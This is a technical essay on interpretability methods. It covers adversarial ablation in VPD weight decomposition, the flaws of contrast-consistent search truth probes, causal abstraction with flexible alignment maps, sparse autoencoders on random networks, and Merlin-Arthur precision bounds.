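SPD draws every source at random, independently and uniformly. The loss is an average over these draws, so a rare failure barely changes it, even with enough draws to test every combination. Suppose the output breaks only when the masks of 20 particular components all fall below one half, which happens in about one draw in a million. Even if each failure adds 10 nats to the loss on its draw, the average rises by only 0.00001 nats. The finished VPD model has a loss of about 0.24 nats under random masks, so training would do very little to fix the fault. With 40 components, the chance is about one in a trillion. The VPD training run covered about 13 billion text positions with one draw each, so the failure would probably never have occurred during training.

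Random draws also miss an ordinary case, in which a researcher removes all the unimportant components to look at the important ones alone. The average of 10,000 independent sources is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, so random masks leave about half of the unimportant weights in place every time and practically never remove nearly all of them.

VPD adds a second reconstruction loss, for which an optimiser sets the sources by gradient ascent. The optimiser calculates how a slight increase in each source would change the reconstruction error, moves every source in the direction that increases the error, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. It can't ablate components with importance 1.

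In the lookup table, the output on (1, 1) is 3 + 4*r*₂ + 5*r*₃ − 9*r*₄, where *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄ are the sources for the second, third and leftover components. Suppose the search starts at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, where the output is 3.4. The gradient of the squared error is (3.2, 4, −7.2). A step of 0.1 times this gradient moves the sources to 0.92, 0.9 and 0 (clipped from −0.22), and the output rises to 11.2. One more step reaches 1, 1 and 0, where the output is 12 and the error is as large as it can be. But if the search starts with all three sources at exactly 0.5, the error and its gradient are zero, and the search never moves. Gradient ascent can therefore miss the worst case, so a low error under attack may only mean that the search was poor.

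Running a long search on every batch would take too much compute, so during training VPD keeps one set of sources from batch to batch and updates it three times per batch. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the decomposition might learn to trap these long-lived sources where they do little damage. They therefore evaluate the result with fresh sources and more steps.

To measure the adversary's effect, they trained a second decomposition without the adversarial loss and left the rest of the training unchanged. The adversary greatly improved the results when the sources were small, that is, when the masks removed most of what the importance network had marked as unimportant. Independent random draws rarely produce such masks. The comparison is fair because both runs kept the frequency penalty, the other main difference between VPD and SPD. But each decomposition was run only once, and the published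 result is a graph without exact figures.

The comparison also doesn't show whether better random masks would have worked as well, because the control run shows only that an adversary beats independent draws. One could instead draw a single overall level for each test and set all the sources near it, which would cover small values without an adversary.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, but not the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. They allowed for 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were live at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 components per position, or 2.1% of the live ones.

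The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71 nats per token. With all components except the leftovers, the loss is 2.72. It rises to 2.84 under random masks and to 2.94 with only the important components. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important components alone miss a lot of what it learned later.

Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved this last figure by training on it directly, but chose not to. They report that a decomposition can reach almost perfect reconstruction with fixed masks of this kind without capturing any more of the original computation.

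Under attack, the decomposition holds up at first and then fails completely:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a KL divergence from the original of at most 10.8 nats. At 320 steps, the attacked model is much worse than this uniform model because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The attack removed or scaled down only components marked as unimportant.

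Many of the importance values are therefore wrong if taken literally. A value of 0 is supposed to mean that removing the component is harmless in any combination, but the attack found combinations in which it isn't. The value supports only the weaker claim that typical removals do little damage. That may be enough for someone who wants to delete one skill from the model, but it doesn't guarantee that explanations of many single inputs will combine into an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

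Other results suggest the components correspond to something real in the network. On the text "The princess lost her crown", removing one component from the original model changes its top prediction after "lost" from "her" to "his". On a short text with an open angle bracket, removing two components lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. These tests alter the original network directly, so an importance network that performed the computation itself could not explain the results.

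Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether allowing the method more components makes it split mechanisms into ever more specialised copies, as a lookup table does. They compared two decompositions, one with eight times as many components available as the other. Only 2.7% of the components in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger one. For transcoders, which instead replace parts of a network with wider and sparser substitutes, the figure was 57.0% for the same increase in size. We would expect this difference if the ablation test prevents splitting, although random masks alone might have the same effect.

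Transcoders can also develop fabricated structure that ablation-trained components seem to avoid. When all the transcoders train together on the final output, the later ones learn to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and they work well only when those errors are present. Transcoders trained on error-free inputs raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested on such inputs, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each received the imperfect output of the ones before it. VPD's components had not learned to rely on one another's errors. VPD did not always have the lowest loss, but it raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every condition.

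A less favourable result is that repeating the decomposition from different random starting points produces different components. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component to its nearest counterpart in another run and measured their similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained components. On a somewhat easier version of this measure, VPD scored about 0.5, while transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one. If so, the components from one run are only one possible way of dividing up the network.

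The method also depends on components being inactive most of the time. In an online discussion, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that it would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses all of them at every position of every text. In theory, the objective should still favour separating circuits that are used nearly all the time, but they did not know whether training would separate them in practice.

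### Six components or 150

The largest differences between ordinary and adversarial testing appeared when Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components behind a single prediction. They now kept the components fixed and let only the importance values change. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of components that still predicts "her", once with simple masks that remove everything outside the set and once with random and adversarial masks together.

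| | Original model | Set found with simple masks | Set found with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | All | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", simple masks | 0.586 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", random masks | – | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | – | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The prediction made by the set of six disappears after only four steps of gradient ascent on the other components, even though the set looks like an excellent explanation. It forms two short pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and another detecting a verb that is often followed by a pronoun, and it still works when "lady" replaces "princess". Using random masks during the search did not solve the problem. A set found that way had 14 components, and its prediction also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

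The six components almost exactly match the strongest pathways in the set of 150, so they are not fabricated, and they are enough to produce the word "her". However, the original model also gives some probability to other words, and the six leave out many components that push towards or against those words. The probability of 0.895 is itself a warning sign, because an explanation that gives "her" a higher probability than the original model's 0.586 must have left out something that lowers it. By this standard the set of 150 is incomplete too, because it gives "her" a probability of 1.000.

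Goodfire, where half of the team works, published an online version of the paper with a second example. In it, a set of 14 components predicts the closing bracket correctly under simple masks but fails completely under adversarial ones. A search with adversarial masks keeps 158 components. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that most other methods for finding small subnetworks probably have the same flaw, because they also test their results without an adversary. The argument is plausible because it doesn't depend on rank-one components, but the evidence so far comes from a few short texts and one small model.

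The comparison also favours the larger sets because an adversary can change only the components outside a set, and a larger set leaves fewer of them. Some of the 144 additional components may be there because the model uses them for this prediction, and others only because an adversary could have misused them, but the experiment can't distinguish the two.

### When an adversary is too strict

An adversary free to choose any ablation could reject a decomposition that is correct in every useful sense. Suppose a network contains 10,000 circuits that are idle on a given input. Because of superposition, each still adds noise to the output, either +0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability. Most of the noise cancels, leaving a typical total of 0.001 × √10,000, or about 0.1, which does little harm to a signal of size 1.

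An adversary can remove every circuit with negative noise and keep the roughly 5,000 with positive noise, which brings the total noise to about 5, far larger than the signal. Random removals have less than a one in 10⁷⁰ chance of pushing the noise even to 1. But training against such an adversary would penalize the decomposition for marking these circuits as unimportant, and the only way to avoid the penalty would be to mark thousands of idle circuits as important. The explanation would then be nearly as complex as the network, so it would again amount to a copy of it.

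Whether this noise is part of how the network works is partly a matter of definition. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, describes such interference weights as real connections between features that are essentially noise, since they don't help the model and may hurt it. It also mentions a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, anyone studying how the model can fail would want to know about them. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the output, but argue that leaving them out makes the description far shorter and reduces accuracy only in extremely rare cases.

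They compromise by making the adversary use the same sources for every text in a batch. Noise from an idle circuit has a different sign on different inputs, so a choice that is harmful on one text is mostly harmless on others. In the example, suppose the adversary must choose one set of removals for 128 inputs with unrelated noise. Each circuit's noise then averages about 0.00007 in magnitude over those inputs. Keeping all the circuits whose average is positive shifts the outputs by about 0.35, compared with 5 when the adversary chooses for a single input. A systematic fault doesn't shrink this way. If ten components are wrongly marked as unimportant and each shifts the output by 0.5 in the same direction on every input, the adversary can still shift the outputs by the full 5.

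This restriction fits how people use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the components that are important only in texts about biology, then use the edited model on all sorts of other texts. That set of removals is very unlikely to match the noise on any one of those other texts.

The attack that produced the divergence of 40.2 nats used the same sources on all 128 texts in its batch, so the divergence can't be explained by sources tailored to each text. The attack could still set tens of thousands of values, so it may have exploited some noise, but most of the damage probably comes from systematic faults. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much higher robustness is possible.

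The restriction has no effect in the search for the components behind "her", because that search uses only one text and so has no other texts to share the sources with. The adversary could exploit noise specific to that text, which could account for part of the drop below 0.0005. Testing the same six components on many sentences about princesses, with one set of sources for all of them, would show how much of the drop comes from this noise.

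During training, the adversary has separate sources for each place in the batch but carries them over to new texts, so it has only three updates to adapt to any one text. This limits its use of noise less directly than shared sources do, and it takes much less compute than a long search.

Both arrangements can also hide real faults. If a wrongly marked component matters on only one text in 128, fixing it improves the batch average by 1/128 of the damage it does on that text, and the adversary gains correspondingly little by targeting it. Mechanisms that the model uses very rarely are therefore the most likely to be missing from a decomposition that passes the test.

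The adversary can also be too strict when a mechanism needs several rank-one components, because VPD groups these only after training. Suppose two components always act together, one adding 2 to an output and the other subtracting 2. Their effects cancel, so removing both is harmless. But the adversary can remove just one, so VPD has to mark both as important. Grouping the components during training would avoid this, because the adversary could then only scale the pair as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often the problem occurs in practice.

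## Methods that find structure in almost any network

The lookup table of training data showed that a weight decomposition can score well with components produced by the method rather than found in the network. Three other well-known methods can also get good scores that come mostly from the method itself. Contrast-consistent search looks for what a language model treats as true, causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm, and sparse autoencoders split activations into recognisable features. The last two can score well even on networks with random weights.

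### A truth probe without labels

A language model can output a false statement even when its activations contain the right answer. Researchers often read such information with a probe, but training one usually requires labelled examples, and people may not know the right labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They argued that few other features in a model would obey this rule.

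Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe converts the model's activation on each text into a probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "no" text, the loss for one question is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

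The first term measures consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, because one of them should be close to 0. The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above 0.5.

The table shows the loss for several ways of answering:

| Probe's output | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
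| 0.4 for every text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 for every text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes" to every question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true answers | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other yes-or-no property | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe that always outputs 0.5 would have zero loss. The confidence term raises its loss to 0.25, though the best constant output, 0.4, has a loss of 0.2. But a probe that answers "yes" to every question is just as uninformative, and its loss is zero even with both terms. To rule it out, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from every "no" activation. A linear probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, is then the same for both groups, so the scores can't be high for every "yes" text and low for every "no"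 text.

The last row is a more serious problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by reporting any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose *h* is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, depending on, for example, whether the question has an even number of letters. If *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. They also proved that, under a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. The change replaces both probabilities with one minus their value on each question where the answer should be different.

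As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, these proofs don't show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training would find it. On a small dataset, though, a linear probe can represent nearly all of them. Suppose each activation has 4,000 numbers and there are 1,000 training questions, which give 2,000 activations. Unless these activations are related in some special way, for any pattern of answers to the training questions, except the same answer to all of them, there is a direction that produces it with a loss as close to zero as we like. Such a direction would usually fail on new questions unless the pattern reflected a property that the model really represents.

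### What the probe picks up

CCS worked fairly well in its first tests, by Burns and colleagues. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, its probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

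Since the loss does not favour truth, the probes' accuracy must have another source. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the texts contain a more prominent feature. They used film reviews, which the probes were meant to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair of texts. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

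In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of Alice's opinion, because a feature that only tracked whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would give the same result. Probes on a model trained to follow instructions were less affected, but they too predicted her opinion when the prompt repeated it several times.

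Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found out why the confidence term matters so much. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one term of the loss at a time. To exclude the solution that always outputs 0.5 without relying on the confidence term, they fixed the length of the probe's direction and removed directions along which the activations don't vary.

| Training objective | Number comparisons | Facts about cities | Film reviews |
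|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| Confidence only | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| Consistency only | 66% | 70% | 60% |
| Consistency only, 0.5 excluded | 59% | 67% | 58% |

The last row differs from the first, so the confidence term does more than prevent the 0.5 solution. It also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, since these make extreme probabilities easier to reach. On these datasets, the difference between a true and a false statement is often one of the largest differences between the paired activations, so the probe finds it. The consistency term, which was supposed to identify truth, adds little. Farquhar and colleagues similarly found that CCS makes much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which ignores consistency.

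Later methods have not solved the problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and a range of other methods on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation and less than 2 from a change of tense, presumably because the model represents these features less strongly.

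They also used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better. Another proposed remedy sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, but it did not change the overall results in their more limited tests. These failures would be hard to notice in real use, because people use such methods when they have no labels to check the answers against.

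### Testing an algorithm by swapping internal states

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how a network computes its output. A researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with intermediate variables, then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. This is stricter than probing, which only shows that an activation contains some information, because it also tests whether the network's output depends on that information.

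For example, a network receives four objects and has to output "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. On the base input A, A, B, B, both pairs match, so the output is "true". On the source input A, C, B, B, the first pair doesn't match. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and copies the part that supposedly holds whether the first pair matches from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the base run's output changes to "false". The share of swaps that produce the output predicted by the algorithm is the interchange intervention accuracy, called swap accuracy below.

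A variable rarely has neurons of its own, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then apply the inverse to get back an ordinary activation. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make as many swaps as possible succeed. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, but researchers usually allow only rotations because they assume that networks store each variable along straight directions.

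Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, the test is almost empty. Some alignment map makes every swap succeed for any algorithm and any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as with strings of text or digital images;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
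- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since an activation still determines the input, the map can compute the input, run the algorithm on it, and put the intermediate variable into the coordinates that the researcher will swap. A swap then usually produces a combination of coordinates that no single input produces. The inverse map can turn this combination into any unused activation, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

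The last assumption covers swaps in which the base and source inputs are the same. Such a swap changes nothing, so the result is the network's own output, which has to be correct. Tests normally combine different inputs, so in practice a flexible map may work even if the network does not solve the task.

Experiments confirmed this. On the matching task, flexible maps reached a swap accuracy above 80% on networks with random weights. On trained networks, rotations had suggested that the third layer no longer held the intermediate variables in an accessible form, but with flexible maps the difference between layers disappeared. The same maps stayed at about 50% for another algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps were still too small. If so, a search can fail to find a map even where the theorem guarantees that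 one exists.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps reached perfect swap accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a map with eight layers had nearly perfect swap accuracy at every stage of the model's training.

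### Generalisation and simpler maps

One reply is to require that an alignment map generalise. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and the flexible map had low swap accuracy on the new names, which suggests that it had partly memorised how to handle particular names. However, the maps had already generalised to ordinary test data, which contained new sentences with names from the training data. A researcher therefore has to choose what should be new in the test, and a degenerate map can pass if the test is too easy.

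The other reply is to keep the map simple. Linear maps became accurate only late in the training of the 410-million-parameter model, roughly as the model learned the task. But their swap accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may also have partly learned the task themselves. Growing evidence also suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers had already debated the same trade-off for probes, and one of several proposed solutions was to use control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise.

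A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can also create a spurious pathway between two real directions in a network. One direction separates the inputs by some feature and the other steers the output, but the network doesn't use the first to control the second.

Their first example is the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose a normal language model has an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. This neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", while an existing direction is −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). An alignment map can use the diagonal between these two directions as its coordinate. Copying the value along the diagonal from "woman"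 to "man" adds 2 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts, so the swap succeeds even though the new neuron can't affect anything.

Trained models have many directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task, even though they don't have artificial neurons like this. Sutter and colleagues trained maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear transformation to just two of the resulting coordinates. Using these maps, they found a strong effect of gender on verb number in Pythia-1b. They also proved that such pathways can exist for linear maps in general and, under stricter conditions, for rotations.

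Their second example is a hypothesis researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B might use a variable for carrying the one when it adds 27 and 64. If so, replacing that variable's value with "no carry", copied from 18 + 11, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found it with high swap accuracy.

Three results suggest that the pathway is spurious:

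- Removing the two-dimensional space that the map used reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%.
- In the coordinates found by the map, the direction that separates the inputs is at right angles to the one that changes the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model does compute, the two directions line up.
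- The same method could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

The third result is probably the most convincing, because it shows that hypotheses known to be wrong also pass the test. The first is weaker, because models can sometimes compensate when a part is missing. The model may still have a carry variable, but high swap accuracy wasn't good evidence for one. Requiring ordinary generalisation wouldn't have helped, since the maps already worked on held-out sentences and sums.

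### Sparse autoencoders and their cheapest solutions

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation *x*, the encoder produces strengths *z*ⱼ, most of them zero and none negative, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions *d*ⱼ, each of length one:

$$\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

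Some versions limit the number of active directions instead of penalising their strengths. In either case, researchers hope each direction will correspond to one feature the model uses, so that a person can label it by looking at the texts that activate it. The dictionary often has 32 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, to make room for features in superposition.

Neither term of the loss depends on the size of the dictionary. Directions that never become active add nothing to the loss, so a dictionary can contain any number of them. They waste computation but don't mislead anyone. Splitting and absorption are worse, because they change what the active directions mean.

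Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two directions of length one at right angles. A dictionary with a direction for each feature reconstructs the activation on the word "snake" by using both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary instead has a direction halfway between the two, it can reconstruct the same activation with that direction alone, at strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" direction then does not activate on "snake", although a person who looked at the other words that activate it would expect it to, and this failure is called absorption. If every word beginning with S gets its own direction, the general feature disappears from the dictionary, which is an extreme form of splitting.

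Among dictionaries that reconstruct every training activation exactly, a lookup table has the lowest penalty. It has a separate direction for each training activation, and the encoder selects the matching one. A weighted sum of directions of length one can't be longer than the sum of their strengths, so the penalty for reconstructing *x* exactly is at least λ times the length of *x*. A lookup table reaches this minimum because it uses only one direction per activation. Real dictionaries are far too small for this, but larger ones have more room for partial lookup tables.

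A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. When all directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions for every activation, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common directions.

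### Random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction and automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. The interpretability scores measure how well a language model can describe the texts that activate a direction.

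*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports more mixed results. On Pythia-1B, the autoencoders for the trained model scored only slightly higher than those for the random one on automated interpretability, but much higher on sparse probing, which tests whether a few directions are enough to predict a concept such as the topic of a text. Part of the difference in sparse probing comes from the networks themselves, since a probe on the full activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% accurate for the random one.

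The 84% also explains why random networks can produce readable features. A network with random weights scrambles its input but preserves much of the information in it, so an autoencoder can still find directions that respond to particular words or topics. These features are real, but they describe the text rather than anything the network has learned to do.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns to use them. In another, the encoder's weights stay random, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. In a third, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160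 active directions out of 73,728.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, best direction | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tests. Causal editing tests whether changing some strengths can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 when the directions stayed near their random values. With a random encoder, only about 30% of directions scored above 0.7.

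Korznikov and colleagues' statistical tests, which cover three layers in two models, don't quite support their conclusion that the partly random autoencoders match the fully trained ones. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at probing with the best direction in 21, and at causal editing in 20. With only three runs of each version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the two are equal. On probing with five directions, the trained version beat the best partly random one by 3% to 8% in every combination of layer and design.

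The ties on causal editing are also less informative than they seem. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. At the other two layers, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One random version scored 0.49 there, even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, so the test can hardly distinguish a good autoencoder from a useless one at those layers.

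The strongest baseline in the table is also the least random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature it has learned, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter minimum of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a learned feature. The score for causal editing then fell to 0.68 and the score for probing with the best direction fell to 0.64, so a fairly small amount of learning improves these scores considerably.

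The versions with completely random parts are a fairer test of the measures. They score well on probing largely because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of directions, some of which will match a concept by chance. A good probing or interpretability score is therefore weak evidence on its own. The comparison doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not the method as a whole.

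### Capacity that the objective does not charge for

All three methods have capacity that their objectives don't penalise. CCS has no complexity term, so its probe can use any direction that separates statements from their negations. Distributed alignment search doesn't penalise a complicated map. A sparse autoencoder's objective penalises activating directions, but not the size of the dictionary they come from.

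Specifying which 160 of the autoencoder's 73,728 directions are active takes about 1,640 bits per activation, not including their strengths. Doubling the dictionary adds roughly one bit for each active direction, or 160 bits. The loss includes none of these bits, and the same omission favored the lookup table in the three-bit example.

Penalizing these bits would discourage large dictionaries and elaborate alignment maps. It would do much less to prevent spurious pathways, which need only two directions and a very small linear map. It also wouldn't help CCS find truth, since a probe for Alice's opinion is just as simple as a probe for the sentiment of a review, and choosing between them requires information from outside the objective.

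That information doesn't have to come from an adversary. Researchers exposed the failures described here using random words, unfamiliar names, absurd hypotheses and random weights, all chosen without an optimiser. Preventing a failure is harder than exposing it. Canavan and colleagues added labels from easier questions to the CCS loss, hoping to steer the probe towards truth. This sometimes helped, but no method they tried, including this one, worked reliably across their tests.

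## What an adversary can guarantee, and under which assumptions

In the experiments so far, adversaries improved some explanations and did little for others, and an explanation that passed an attack could still fail in ways the attack had missed. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, proved a stronger result, a lower bound on how much the shown features reveal about the class. The bound depends on two error rates measurable on test data and two quantities that are much harder to measure.

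Here the three-player game from the first section uses parts of the input instead of concepts. Merlin shows the classifier, Arthur, parts that help, Morgana shows parts that mislead, and Arthur may abstain. The names come from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover.

### Why a private code fails

Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Without Morgana, Arthur learns this code and is always right, although neither feature is related to the class.

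Morgana can send the same signals for the wrong pictures. Given a boat, Morgana shows the sky, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur does better by abstaining when shown either sea or sky, so Merlin can no longer use them and has to show something that boats have and islands lack.

This works because both provers can show only what is in the picture. If Morgana could send any message, she could fool Arthur every time by copying Merlin's message for the other class, even if Merlin were honest.

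### From two error rates to a bound

Let ε_c be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selection, and ε_s the share on which Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's. Completeness is 1 − ε_c and soundness is 1 − ε_s, each measured on the class where it is lowest.

The bound concerns a third quantity, average precision. When Merlin selects a feature from one input, the feature's precision is the probability that a second input, drawn at random from all those containing the feature, belongs to the same class. Average precision is the mean of this probability over the inputs that Merlin explains. Merlin didn't choose the feature for the second input, so a code can't raise the score. The sea has a precision of 0.5, even when Merlin's choice of it identifies boats perfectly.

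With two equally common classes and a Morgana that never misses an opportunity, the argument runs as follows for boats:

1. Let *F* be the set of features with which Merlin convinces Arthur that a picture shows a boat. At least 1 − ε_c of boat pictures contain a feature from *F*.
2. At most ε_s of island pictures contain one, because Morgana could show it and Arthur would answer "boat".
3. As a set, then, these features are at most ε_s/(1 − ε_c) times as common among islands as among boats.
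4. Suppose that the same ratio holds on average for each feature separately. A feature that is *r* times as common in the wrong class points to the wrong class with probability *r*/(1 + *r*), which here is at most ε_s/(1 − ε_c + ε_s).
5. On up to ε_c of inputs Merlin fails to convince Arthur, and the proof assumes the worst about the features shown there.

The same holds for islands, so

$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s}$$

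If a feature has precision *p*, the uncertainty that remains about the class is the binary entropy

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When two classes are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about the class, so Merlin's features carry at least 1 − *H*_b(precision) bits on average, provided the bound on precision is above 0.5. With completeness and soundness both at 90%, precision is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. *H*_b(0.8) is 0.72, so the guarantee is only 0.28 bits. At 99% each, it is 0.86 bits.

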